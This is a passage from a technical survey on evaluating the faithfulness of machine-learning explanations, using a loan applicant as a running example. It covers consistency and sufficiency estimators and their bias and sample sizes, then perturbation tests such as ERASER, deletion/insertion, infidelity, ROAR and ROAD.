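which reaches 0.9 at about 4,700 samples. In the experiment it took 4,300. The leaves of a real tree differ in size, so exact agreement would have been a coincidence. With 64 equally likely leaves, about 150 samples are enough. They found the same pattern on other datasets, and also when a nearest-neighbor model explained itself.

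An evaluator can see how large this bias could be by recording uniqueness, the share of sampled inputs whose explanation no other sampled input received. Each of those inputs scored 0 for consistency, but its true score could be as high as 1. Ignoring sampling error, the true consistency therefore lies between $\widehat{M}$ and $\widehat{M}$ plus the uniqueness. For the six applicants, the range is 0.5 to 0.67.

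The true value also has a lower bound. If the model can give $k$ different decisions, two random draws from any group agree with probability at least $1/k$, because the sum of squared shares is smallest when all the shares are equal. For a model that only accepts or refuses, global consistency therefore can't be below 0.5. An estimate well below 0.5 for such a model must be too low, usually because of explanations that appear only once in the sample.

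### How many inputs are enough

The estimate also varies from sample to sample. Replacing one sampled input changes its own fraction, and also the fractions of the inputs that shared its old explanation or share its new one. In a large group, one arrival or departure barely moves anybody's fraction, and in a small group there are few fractions to move. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the replacement changes the estimate by at most $4/n$, and a standard inequality then limits the variance to $4/n$ as well. Adding the square of the bias gives their Theorem 1:

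$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\big] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\, \exp\!\big(-(n-1)\,q(\pi)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the true global score. With 1,000 inputs, the variance term is 0.004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.063.

The theorem is stated for both measures, but the step about replacing one input holds only for consistency, because each input has one explanation but can satisfy any number of rules. Suppose the model rejects every application, no two ordinary applicants are alike, and each gets a rule that applies only to them and to one rare kind of application, which makes up 0.1% of the total. True sufficiency is 1. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the rare application doesn't appear, in which case every fraction is zero. If it does appear, nearly every fraction is 1. The mean squared error is about 0.37, while the theorem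 would limit it to 0.14. The example is contrived, and a lender with a few dozen broad rules needn't worry about it. But with narrow, overlapping rules, it would be safer to draw several samples and check how much the sufficiency estimate varies.

To get a sample size out of the theorem, one needs to know something about how common each explanation is. Corollary 1 asks only for $K$, the number of different explanations the explainer can give. The mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ if

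$$n \ge K \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon} \log \frac{3}{\epsilon}.$$

The corollary calls for far more inputs than necessary. For the tree with 2,048 leaves, an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the corollary calls for 14 million inputs, but the whole Adult dataset has only 48,842. By Theorem 1, about 4,800 inputs are enough if the leaves are equally likely.

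A better bound for consistency doesn't require equal leaves. The maximum of $p \exp(-(n-1)p)$ is about $0.37/(n-1)$, at $p = 1/(n-1)$. Summing over $K$ explanations limits the bias to about $0.37K/(n-1)$, so fewer than 8,000 inputs are enough for the large tree. As a rough guide, a sample with ten times as many inputs as there are possible explanations has a downward bias of less than 0.04.

Explanations are easier to check when there are few distinct ones. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as compression. An explainer that sorts a million applicants into 50 reasons is easy to evaluate, but this may be impossible for one that writes each applicant an individual letter.

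### An explainer that nobody can verify

They prove the impossibility as Claim 2. Suppose a population is infinite, no single applicant has a positive probability of being drawn, and a model refuses exactly half the population. One lender prints a fresh random number on each letter as the explanation. No two applicants share an explanation, so consistency is 1. A second lender pairs each refused applicant with a successful one and prints the same fresh random number on both letters, so consistency is 0.5. If an explanation applies only to the people who receive it, sufficiency has the same values.

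With probability 1, a finite sample contains no two members of the same pair. The auditor sees a list of random numbers without repeats with either lender, so no calculation on that list can distinguish the lenders. The problem also arises in finite populations. If a million applicants form 500,000 pairs and the auditor reads 100 letters, the chance of finding even one pair is about 0.5%.

The proof requires explanations whose content provides no information. Real attributions do provide some, since an applicant with +24 for income and one with +23 have clearly received similar explanations. In the published version of their paper, Dasgupta and colleagues leave as an open problem whether assuming that similar inputs have similar attributions could improve the estimates. Evaluators who can't make that assumption have to group the explanations themselves.

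### Four ways to highlight a film review

In their first experiment on explainers of different quality, Dasgupta and colleagues used 10,433 film reviews. They trained a linear model on 80% of them to predict whether a review was favorable. The model treated each review as a bag of words, ignoring word order. They then compared four explainers on five samples of 1,000 reviews from the remainder. Top Coefficient reads the model's weights and highlights the word with the largest weight, positive or negative. Anchors can only query the model. First Word highlights the first word, and All Words highlights every word.

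| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Reported uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three are in the order one would hope for. All Words, like an explanation that repeats the whole application form, should score 1 on both measures by definition, but no explanation occurred twice in the sample, so every fraction was zero. Dasgupta and colleagues regard this as suitably conservative, because the estimator gives a low score where it has no evidence. But a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the explainer is bad or the sample provided no evidence.

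First Word has the same problem to a lesser degree. There are only two possible predictions, so its true consistency is at least 0.5 and the estimate of 0.37 must be too low.

The last column is also puzzling. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as the fraction of test data whose explanations were unique. If half of the inputs had unique explanations, half of the per-input fractions would be zero and consistency could be no higher than 0.5, yet Top Coefficient scored 0.69. Several of their results for SHAP also break this limit. The column would make sense if it showed the number of different explanations divided by the number of inputs, so that an explanation shared by 50 reviews counted once.

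On that reading, the share of unrepeated explanations is at most the figure in the column, so we can still use that figure to bound the true values. Allowing for the floor, First Word's consistency is between 0.5 and 0.76, and Anchors' is between 0.54 and 0.98. Anchors is very likely the better explainer, but the consistency figures alone don't prove it.

### Two anchors for one person

A stricter explainer can be more faithful and harder to check at the same time. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with the census record mentioned earlier, a 38-year-old who works in farming and fishing and whom the model, a set of boosted trees, places in the lower income group. They ran the anchor search twice. When the required precision was 0.5, it returned a rule with one condition, an education level no higher than finishing high school. When the required precision was 0.95, it added two more, no capital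 gains and a census sampling weight of at most 116,736. (The sampling weight says how many people in the population a record stands for. It is an odd reason for anyone's income, but it was one of the 14 fields in the data.)

The long rule had a sufficiency of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the short rule. The model made the same prediction for 1,655 of the 1,690 test records to which the long rule applied. Both rules had a local consistency of 1, but 2,364 records got the short rule as their explanation and only 53 got the long one. At 95% confidence, the true consistency is therefore above 0.998 for the short rule, but only above about 0.945 for the long one.

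For a single explanation like this, the estimate is the fraction of matching inputs with the same prediction, and its accuracy depends on how many matches there are. About 600 matches are enough to put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 90% confidence. Finding that many is difficult. Only about one test record in 300 got the longer anchor, so a random sample would need about 180,000 people to produce 600 matches.

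On the whole dataset and on five others, stricter anchors had higher sufficiency and more distinct explanations, but lower estimated consistency. The bias would cause some of that fall even if the stricter anchors were just as consistent, and the published scores don't separate its effect from a real drop in consistency.

### Rounding the explanation

Attributions are the hardest case because they rarely repeat exactly. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the consistency of SHAP for boosted trees they trained on six datasets. These were Adult and five others, covering heart patients, chess positions, scribes of a medieval Bible, a bank's telephone marketing and types of forest. The researchers scored the raw attributions and five coarser versions. In two versions, every attribution was rounded down, to two decimal places or to one. The other three kept only the sign of each attribution, the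 order of the features, or the signs of the five largest attributions.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Raw | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs | Order | Top five signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Chess (17) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Bible scribes (12) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Bank marketing (2) | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
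| Adult (2) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Forest (7) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

On Adult, changing only the number of decimal places in the SHAP values raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.95. Exact SHAP values are perfectly consistent under the conditions given earlier, so the 0.02 reflects a lack of repeated values. The best number of decimal places depends on the dataset. One works well for the bank data but is useless for chess, where the attributions still hardly repeat. The estimate for counterfactuals also depends on how they are expressed. On Adult, their estimated consistency was 0 when each explanation was a complete altered record, and 0.91 when it listed only which fields to raise and which to lower.

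Rounding SHAP's attributions creates a different explainer, and the score measures that explainer's faithfulness rather than SHAP's. If the lender scores attributions rounded to the nearest ten, our applicant's explanation is +20 for income, +10 for debt and 0 for years in the job, and the score applies to letters that contain those rounded numbers. A lender that sends only the signs should quote the score for signs, even if another version scored better.

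The true consistency of the rounded explainer is a lower bound on that of the original. Rounding merges groups of inputs, and merging can't raise the true consistency, because the sum of squared shares in a merged group is never more than the average of the sums in the groups that went into it. The rounded SHAP values on Adult scored 0.95, so the raw ones are at least about as consistent. High consistency in the original doesn't imply high consistency after rounding, since rounding can put loan refusals and approvals in the same group.

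Coarser explanations thus have fewer unrepeated cases and lower or equal true consistency, so an estimate can be low either because few explanations repeat or because true consistency is low. With signs only, the estimate for the forest data was 0.13, and the number of different explanations was 89% of the number of inputs. Since every repeated explanation uses up at least two inputs, at least 78% of the inputs had an explanation that no other input shared. The 0.13 is therefore almost no evidence about faithfulness. For LIME on the chess data, rounded to one decimal place, the estimate was 0.11, but the number of different explanations was close to 0% of the number of inputs. Many positions shared each explanation and the model gave them different labels, so the low estimate reflects low consistency.

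Dasgupta and colleagues advise trying several ways of coarsening to find the best one for a given dataset and explainer. Anyone who does this should choose the coarsening on one sample and report its score on another, because the highest of several estimates is high partly by chance.

### The same explainers on two populations

To show how much the choice of population can matter, Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data at random into two populations. People who earned $50,000 or less went into the first with probability 0.75, and people who earned more with probability 0.25. About 90% of the first population were in the lower income group, while the second was split almost evenly between the two groups.

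Consistency differed between the two populations for all four explainers of the same model: anchors with a required precision of 0.7, SHAP and LIME rounded to one decimal place, and counterfactuals reduced to the direction of each change. Anchors were the most consistent on the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP was the most consistent on the second, at 0.885, so a company that chose the best explainer for one population would have chosen the wrong one for the other.

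The two winning scores are also less comparable than they look. An explainer that gives everyone the same empty explanation puts them all in one group. If the model's predictions are divided roughly as the incomes are, that explainer scores $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ on the first population and 0.5 on the second. SHAP's 0.885 is about 0.39 above this baseline, while the anchors' 0.934 is only about 0.11 above it.

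In the published version, Dasgupta and colleagues add that the measures are a tool for comparing explainers, and that the exact values matter less. But the bias can also affect comparisons. If two explainers are equally consistent, the one that gives more varied explanations will usually get the lower estimate on the same sample.

### Reporting a score

A consistency of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured and how. Suppose the lender reports a consistency of 0.91 for attributions rounded to the nearest ten, estimated from 5,000 of last year's applicants at its existing branches, 3% of whom had an explanation that nobody else got. A reader can work out that the true value is probably between 0.91 and 0.94, allowing for sampling error, and that it applies to the rounded attributions and may not hold for the new branch in the richer town. If the lender adds that it refuses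 30% of applicants, the reader can also calculate that an empty explanation would have scored 0.58.

Uniqueness in such a report should be the share of inputs whose explanation was given to no other input in the sample, because that share limits the bias. For sufficiency, the corresponding figure is the share of inputs whose explanation applied to no other input in the sample. The second share can be much smaller, as it was for the six applicants.

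### Later uses

*DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) is the largest application of both measures so far, but it leaves out these details. It describes a system that estimates how much a treatment would change one person's outcome. For a premature baby, the system might produce the rule "weight at most 1.5 and mother's age at most 19". It then finds the babies in a database who satisfy the rule and compares the outcomes of treated and untreated babies. The rule is the explanation and also determines the estimate, so two babies with the same rule get the same prediction, which makes consistency perfect by construction.

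"DISCRET: Synthesizing Faithful Explanations For Treatment Effect Estimation" compares DISCRET with several other explainers on six datasets. Because the predictions were continuous, the paper sorts them into equal buckets and treats two predictions in the same bucket as the same. It reduces attributions to their most important features. DISCRET's consistency was 1.00 on three of the datasets, 0.98 and 0.97 on two more, and 0.79 on satellite images from Uganda. Explainers applied to a neural network after training mostly scored very low. Lore, which produces rules, scored 0.000 on all six datasets, and anchors scored between 0.000 and 0.293.

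The scores that Wu and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that after-the-fact explanations are rarely faithful. They call their estimator unbiased, which it is not, and they give no figures for uniqueness. True consistency can't be zero; with ten buckets, for example, it is at least 0.1. Lore's score of 0.000 on six datasets therefore suggests that its rules almost never repeated, in which case their consistency is unknown. DISCRET's own score of 0.79 is also hard to explain unless some of its explanations rarely repeated, because its design guarantees a consistency of 1.

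Sufficiency scores are more informative than consistency scores about Lore, because a rule can apply to people whose own explanation is a different rule. Lore's sufficiency was 0.32 on the data about premature babies, where its consistency was 0.000. DISCRET had the highest sufficiency on four datasets, with 0.56 on the premature babies and more than 0.99 on one of the others. On the Ugandan images it scored 0.10, below Lore, anchors and a distilled decision tree. A rule that determines one person's prediction may not determine the predictions of everyone else who satisfies it, because DISCRET may have given them different rules.

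Later papers use the terms "consistency" and "sufficiency" differently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists Dasgupta and colleagues' measure under "Sufficiency" but describes it as comparing inputs that received the same or similar explanations, which is consistency. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), "consistency" means that an explainer returns similar explanations across repeated runs. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check what each score measures.

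That 2026 evaluation also contains a test close to sufficiency. It adds features one at a time, in the explainer's order of importance, until every input in the dataset with the same values for those features has the same prediction. The fewer features this takes, the better the ranking. Unrepeated cases affect this test in the opposite direction from $\widehat{M}$. Once only the original input has the chosen values, the condition is automatically true and the search stops. On a small dataset, or one with many possible values for each field, a short list of features may show only that the input was unusual.

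A low sufficiency score may also be the best any explainer could achieve. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, study explanations that highlight part of a text or molecule and apply to anything containing that part. In their example, the review "great" is favorable and the review "not great" is unfavorable. Highlighting all of the first review still isn't sufficient, because the second also contains "great". All Words has a true sufficiency of 1 only if its explanation also excludes any further words. Application forms avoid this problem because they all have the same fields, so one complete form is never part of a different one.

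They derive a ceiling for each input. Let $c$ be the share of all inputs that contain the whole of $x$, and $m$ the share of those with the same decision as $x$. Any piece of $x$ also occurs in everything that contains $x$, so at least $c(1-m)$ of all inputs satisfy the explanation and get another decision. No explainer can have a local sufficiency at $x$ above

$$1 - c(1-m).$$

Weinbauer and colleagues calculated this ceiling on ten datasets, using the labels in the data in place of a model's decisions. Nine datasets contained at least one input that was part of another input with a different label. In a dataset of phrases from film reviews, 21% of the phrases were of this kind, but such overlaps are common there because the dataset includes both sentences and fragments of them. The lowest ceiling for any of these phrases was 0.86. In another dataset, the ceiling for one protein was 0.58.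 For a model that reproduces those labels, an explanation of that protein with a sufficiency of 0.55 would therefore be close to the best possible.

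## Testing feature attributions by changing the input

Most tests of attributions and rationales alter some features of an input, measure how much the model's score changes, and compare that change with what the explanation implies. For example, if a lender's explanation cites debt but its model uses postcodes instead, changing the debt on one application can reveal the mismatch, which sampling real applicants can't do.

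### Removing the marked features, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two such tests for text. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Let $R$ be a rationale, $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without the marked words, and $x^R$ the input with nothing but the marked words. The score $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then

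$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{rationale sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R).$$

Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the prediction depends on the marked words, so it should be high. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. Rationale sufficiency tests the claim that the marked words are enough on their own, so it should be low. (The sufficiency of Dasgupta and colleagues tests the same claim on real inputs instead of an altered one.)

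We can run both tests on the loan model using points instead of probabilities and replacing any removed field with an average value. Our applicant scored 80. She scores 56 without her income and 69 with only her income, so a rationale that marks only income has a comprehensiveness of 24 (80 − 56) and a rationale sufficiency of 11 (80 − 69). If the rationale also marks her debt, comprehensiveness rises to 37 and rationale sufficiency falls to −2, which is negative because her years in the job, the field left out, had counted against her.

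To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by keeping the $k$ words with the highest scores, where $k$ is the average number of words that people marked in that dataset. To depend less on one choice of $k$, they also take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the drops. They score random rankings in the same way for comparison. Three of their datasets give these averages, with comprehensiveness first and rationale sufficiency second:

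| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.14, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.33 |
| Checking claims | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| Comparing sentences | 0.11, 0.58 | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.39 | 0.08, 0.49 |

Attention here means the weights that the network uses to combine words. These weights agreed with the human marks better than the other rankings did on five of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on all seven. On the claims, attention did about as well as a random ranking. These results show that an explanation can look right to people and still fail a test against the model. The models date from 2019, so the figures are only weak evidence about attention in later ones.

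DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply the two tests to models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg want these models to pass the same tests as any other. The classifier can't use the discarded words, but the selector has read the whole text, so its choice of words could reveal the answer to the classifier.

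### Following a whole ranking

With images, evaluators usually remove the pixels step by step and watch the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two measures of this kind along with an explainer that scores pixels by masking random parts of a picture. Let $S_k$ be the set of the most important pixels after $k$ steps, out of $L$ steps in total. The deletion score is the area under the curve of $s(x^{\setminus S_k})$, and the insertion score is the area under the curve of $s(x^{S_k})$. Roughly,

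$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x^{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x^{S_k}).$$

A good ranking should give a low deletion value, because the score drops sharply early on as pixels are removed, and a high insertion value, because the score recovers early as pixels are restored.

For our applicant, SHAP ranks income first, debt second and years in the job last. Replacing the fields by their averages in that order takes her score from 80 to 56, then 43, then 45. The mean of these four scores is 56. The reverse order gives 80, 82, 69 and 45, with a mean of 69, which is worse. Both measures ignore the sizes of the attributions, so an explanation that gave income 100 points and debt one point would do just as well as the correct figures.

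Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels differently for each measure. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value. Blurring a small region would have little effect, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the picture and sharpen it bit by bit. An oval region appearing first on a plain canvas might have been classified as a balloon because of its shape.

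*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real picture and so tests the model on inputs close to it, while insertion starts far from it. This argument is reasonable for the first few steps, but by the last steps deletion has also produced a nearly blank picture. The paper's own explainer was also strongest on deletion.

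For tables of data, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, use noise in place of removal. OpenXAI is a software library for testing explainers, and three of its datasets concern lending or credit. The prediction gap on important features, PGI, adds random noise to the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score moves on average:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|s(x) - s(x')|\,\big].$$

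The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds noise to all the other features. PGI should be high and PGU low, and OpenXAI summarizes each over a range of $k$. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a feature counts as important whether the noise raises or lowers the score.

Adding noise to an applicant's values tests a different claim from replacing them with averages. Suppose an applicant earns £42,000, owes £25,000 and has three years in the job. Her score is 58, which is 13 points worse than the average of 45, and SHAP attributes all 13 points to debt because her income and time in the job are exactly average. But changing income by £1,000 moves the score twice as far as changing debt by £1,000. If we add equal amounts of noise, an explanation with income as the important feature therefore gets a better PGI than SHAP's, even though her income doesn't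 explain why she scores worse than the average applicant.

### Checking the numbers

None of these measures tests whether +24 is the right number for income. Infidelity does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score responds to changes. They draw a change $I$ at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, subtract it from the input, and take the average squared error of the prediction:

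$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower score is better. The changes to the input might move every feature to a baseline, move only a random subset of features, or use a noisy baseline.

The formula requires care with units. Moving our applicant's income from £30,000 to £42,000 means $I = -12$ for that field. The gradient, −2 per thousand pounds, correctly predicts a drop of $-12 \times -2 = 24$. SHAP's attribution of +24 is already the predicted drop, so multiplying it by −12 gives −288, which is meaningless. To use SHAP values in the formula, we have to either divide each one by the corresponding difference or let $I$ record only which fields changed. Yeh and colleagues distinguish attributions that are rates, like the gradient, from those that are contributions, like SHAP values, and advise comparing only attributions of the same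 kind.

We can calculate which attribution has the lowest possible infidelity. It is the least-squares fit of the score changes to the input changes,

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x) - s(x-I))\big],$$

provided that the inverse exists. The answer depends on the distribution of $I$. With tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. If each change sets a single feature to zero, the best attribution gives every feature the drop that its own removal causes. Yeh and colleagues also give a distribution over subsets for which Shapley values win. An evaluator who picks the changes is therefore partly picking the winner, and an infidelity score means little unless the report says which changes produced it.

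Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure a correlation instead of an error. Fix a number $n$ of features to replace. For every subset $S$ of that size, add up the attributions of the features in $S$ and record the drop in the score when a baseline replaces them. Faithfulness correlation is

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Big).$$

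There are usually too many subsets to try, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them, and they warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

A faithfulness correlation of 1 is easier to get than an infidelity of 0. Doubling every attribution doesn't change the correlation, and neither does adding the same number to every attribution, because all the subsets have the same size. Our applicant's correct attributions are +24, +13 and −2. If an explainer reported +34, +23 and +8, its faithfulness correlation would still be 1, even though the +8 would wrongly indicate that her five years in the job had counted against her.

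### When either factor is enough, and when both are needed

All these tests are harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose two lenders consider only two factors, high debt (A) and low income (B). The first refuses anyone with either factor, while the second refuses only people with both. Both lenders therefore refuse an applicant who has high debt and low income. The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, the baseline is an applicant with neither factor, and the rationale marks A.

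| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale sufficiency of A (best: 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of A (best: 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean infidelity of the Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With the first lender, A alone leads to a refusal, so rationale sufficiency is perfect. But removing A leaves B, which also leads to a refusal, so comprehensiveness is as bad as it would be for an irrelevant feature. With the second lender, removing A gets her the loan, so comprehensiveness is perfect, but A alone does not lead to a refusal. Someone who used only one of the two measures would approve the rationale at one lender and reject it at the other.

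Marking both factors gives perfect scores on both measures at both lenders. That explanation is correct, but the applicant can't tell from it whether paying off her debt would get her the loan.

She can't learn this from the Shapley values either. At the first lender, whichever factor is added first gets the full point, and at the second, whichever is added last gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each factor gets 0.5 at both lenders. The Shapley values therefore predict drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for removing A, B, and both together. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 1 at the first lender and 1, 1 and 1 at the second. At both lenders, the squared errors are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, with a mean of 1/6.

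No pair of numbers has zero infidelity here. At the first lender, for example, A and B would both have to be 0 but add up to 1. If the three removals count equally, the best values are 1/3 each at the first lender and 2/3 each at the second, with an infidelity of 1/9 in both cases. These values distinguish the two lenders, but they no longer add up to the difference between the applicant and the baseline. If we require them to, the best values are again 0.5 each. Faithfulness correlation is undefined in this example because removing either factor alone has the same effect, which leaves no variation to correlate.

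How an explainer splits joint effects can change the reasons an applicant receives. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a refusal letter with room for two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first pair, so the letter lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the first pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would solve this case, but it would assign zero to both factors at a lender where either one alone raises the score as much as both together. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity,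 comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### What stands in for a removed feature

A tester can delete a word from a text, but every field in an application form and every pixel in a picture needs some value. Sarpong and Commey list the usual substitutes, including zero, the average, a blurred copy and a value from another training input.

Zero is often not a neutral value. If we remove our applicant's income by setting it to zero, her refusal score rises from 80 to 140, because the model scores her as someone who earns nothing. The comprehensiveness of income is then −60, which makes it look as if her income had helped her. Zero works better for debt, since many people have none.

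Replacing a feature with its average avoids this problem but has others. The test can't show the importance of a feature that is already average, and the average may describe nobody. If half of all applicants earn £20,000 and the other half £64,000, an income of £42,000 is as unusual as zero. Shanklin and colleagues report that, under the official interpretation of the US credit rule, a lender may find its principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. They prefer the second comparison for refusal letters, because the letter should explain why this person didn't qualify.

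Noise and blur suit some inputs better than others. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels from a photograph loses very little information, because the remaining pixels show what was there. They therefore remove whole squares.

Drawing the replacement from real data seems safest, but we still have to decide which data. We could draw an income from all applicants, or only from applicants whose other fields match hers. Sarpong and Commey call these the marginal and conditional choices, and note that they are the same only if the features are independent.

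In the example of the lender that refuses by postcode, everyone with high debt lives in a refused postcode. If we give a refused applicant with high debt the postcode of another applicant with high debt, the model still refuses the application. The postcode therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even though it is the only field the model uses. If we instead draw the postcode from all applicants, some of the altered applications succeed, and the test correctly detects that the postcode matters. But those successful applications describe people with high debt in postcodes where no such people live.

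### Strange inputs

The made-up input does no harm when the model is a simple list of postcodes, but a neural network is less predictable. Training fixes its behavior on inputs like those in the training data, and two networks that agree on all of those can disagree about a form with no income or a photograph with gray holes in it. When the score drops after a removal, it may be because the model lost important information or because the input no longer resembles the training data. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

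Some published scores are hard to interpret for this reason. On one of the ERASER reading comprehension datasets, keeping only the words that LIME ranked highest made the model more confident than it was on the full text, by an average of 0.08. The other words may have been a distraction, or the model may have been overconfident about a string of disconnected words.

Comparing an explainer's ranking with random rankings partly controls for the strangeness of the altered text, because removing random words also makes text strange. If removing the explainer's words causes a much larger drop than removing random words, strangeness alone is a less likely explanation. But the control is inexact, because removing a solid patch from a photograph makes it strange in a different way from removing the same number of scattered pixels, and some explainers tend to select patches while others tend to select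 scattered pixels.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that evaluators should use only altered inputs that the model has been prepared for. They borrow Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an explanation should mean what people take it to mean. Someone who reads that a word was important will suppose that the model learned this from its data. If the score instead depends on how the model happens to react to inputs it wasn't trained to handle, the explanation misleads the reader. The oldest of several ways to prepare a model is to retrain it.

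### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
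4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, then repeat everything with larger fractions.

The new model was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so the altered test images resemble its training data. If it is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels must have contained information that the rest of the picture did not. A steeper fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the explainer identified informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a ranking that put the useless features first. After retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

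*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For three well-known explainers, including one that approximates SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Either these explainers had ranked the pixels badly or the remaining pixels contained the same information as the removed ones.

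The procedure also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight explainers at five levels of removal with three repeats, which took 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs, so the comparison used CIFAR-10. Hooker and colleagues repeat each training run five times.

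A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the model whose decisions we wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's accuracies come from retrained models, so they indicate which features matter in the dataset. In the postcode lender example, an explainer correctly reports that the model uses only the postcode. We delete the postcodes and train a new model, which learns to use debt instead and is exactly as accurate as before. Under ROAR, the explainer has failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

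Retraining also lets the new model learn from which boxes are blank. Suppose an explainer marks the income box on every form that the original model rejected and the years-in-job box on every form that it approved. After we blank out the marked boxes, a new model can predict every decision by checking which box is empty. Because its accuracy is perfect, the marked boxes seem unimportant, whether or not the original model relied on them.

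### Filling the gaps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors and adds a little noise to make the gaps hard to see. ROAD then measures the original model's accuracy on the altered images, without retraining.

To justify skipping retraining, which takes a lot of computation, the ROAD paper ranks explainers both with and without it, filling in the removed pixels the same way each time. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, so retraining changes the ranking little once the removed pixels are filled in. Skipping retraining also means that ROAD tests the model being explained, unlike ROAR, which tests retrained copies.

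But the agreement can't show that either ranking is correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; current version from a 2026 workshop) finds that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias toward blurry attributions. It argues from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that blurring a finished map can't add information about the model. So if the blurred map scores better, the score is measuring something besides faithfulness.

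An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers noticed that the two best explainers produced smooth maps. Their own explainer performed about as well as those two once they smoothed its map.

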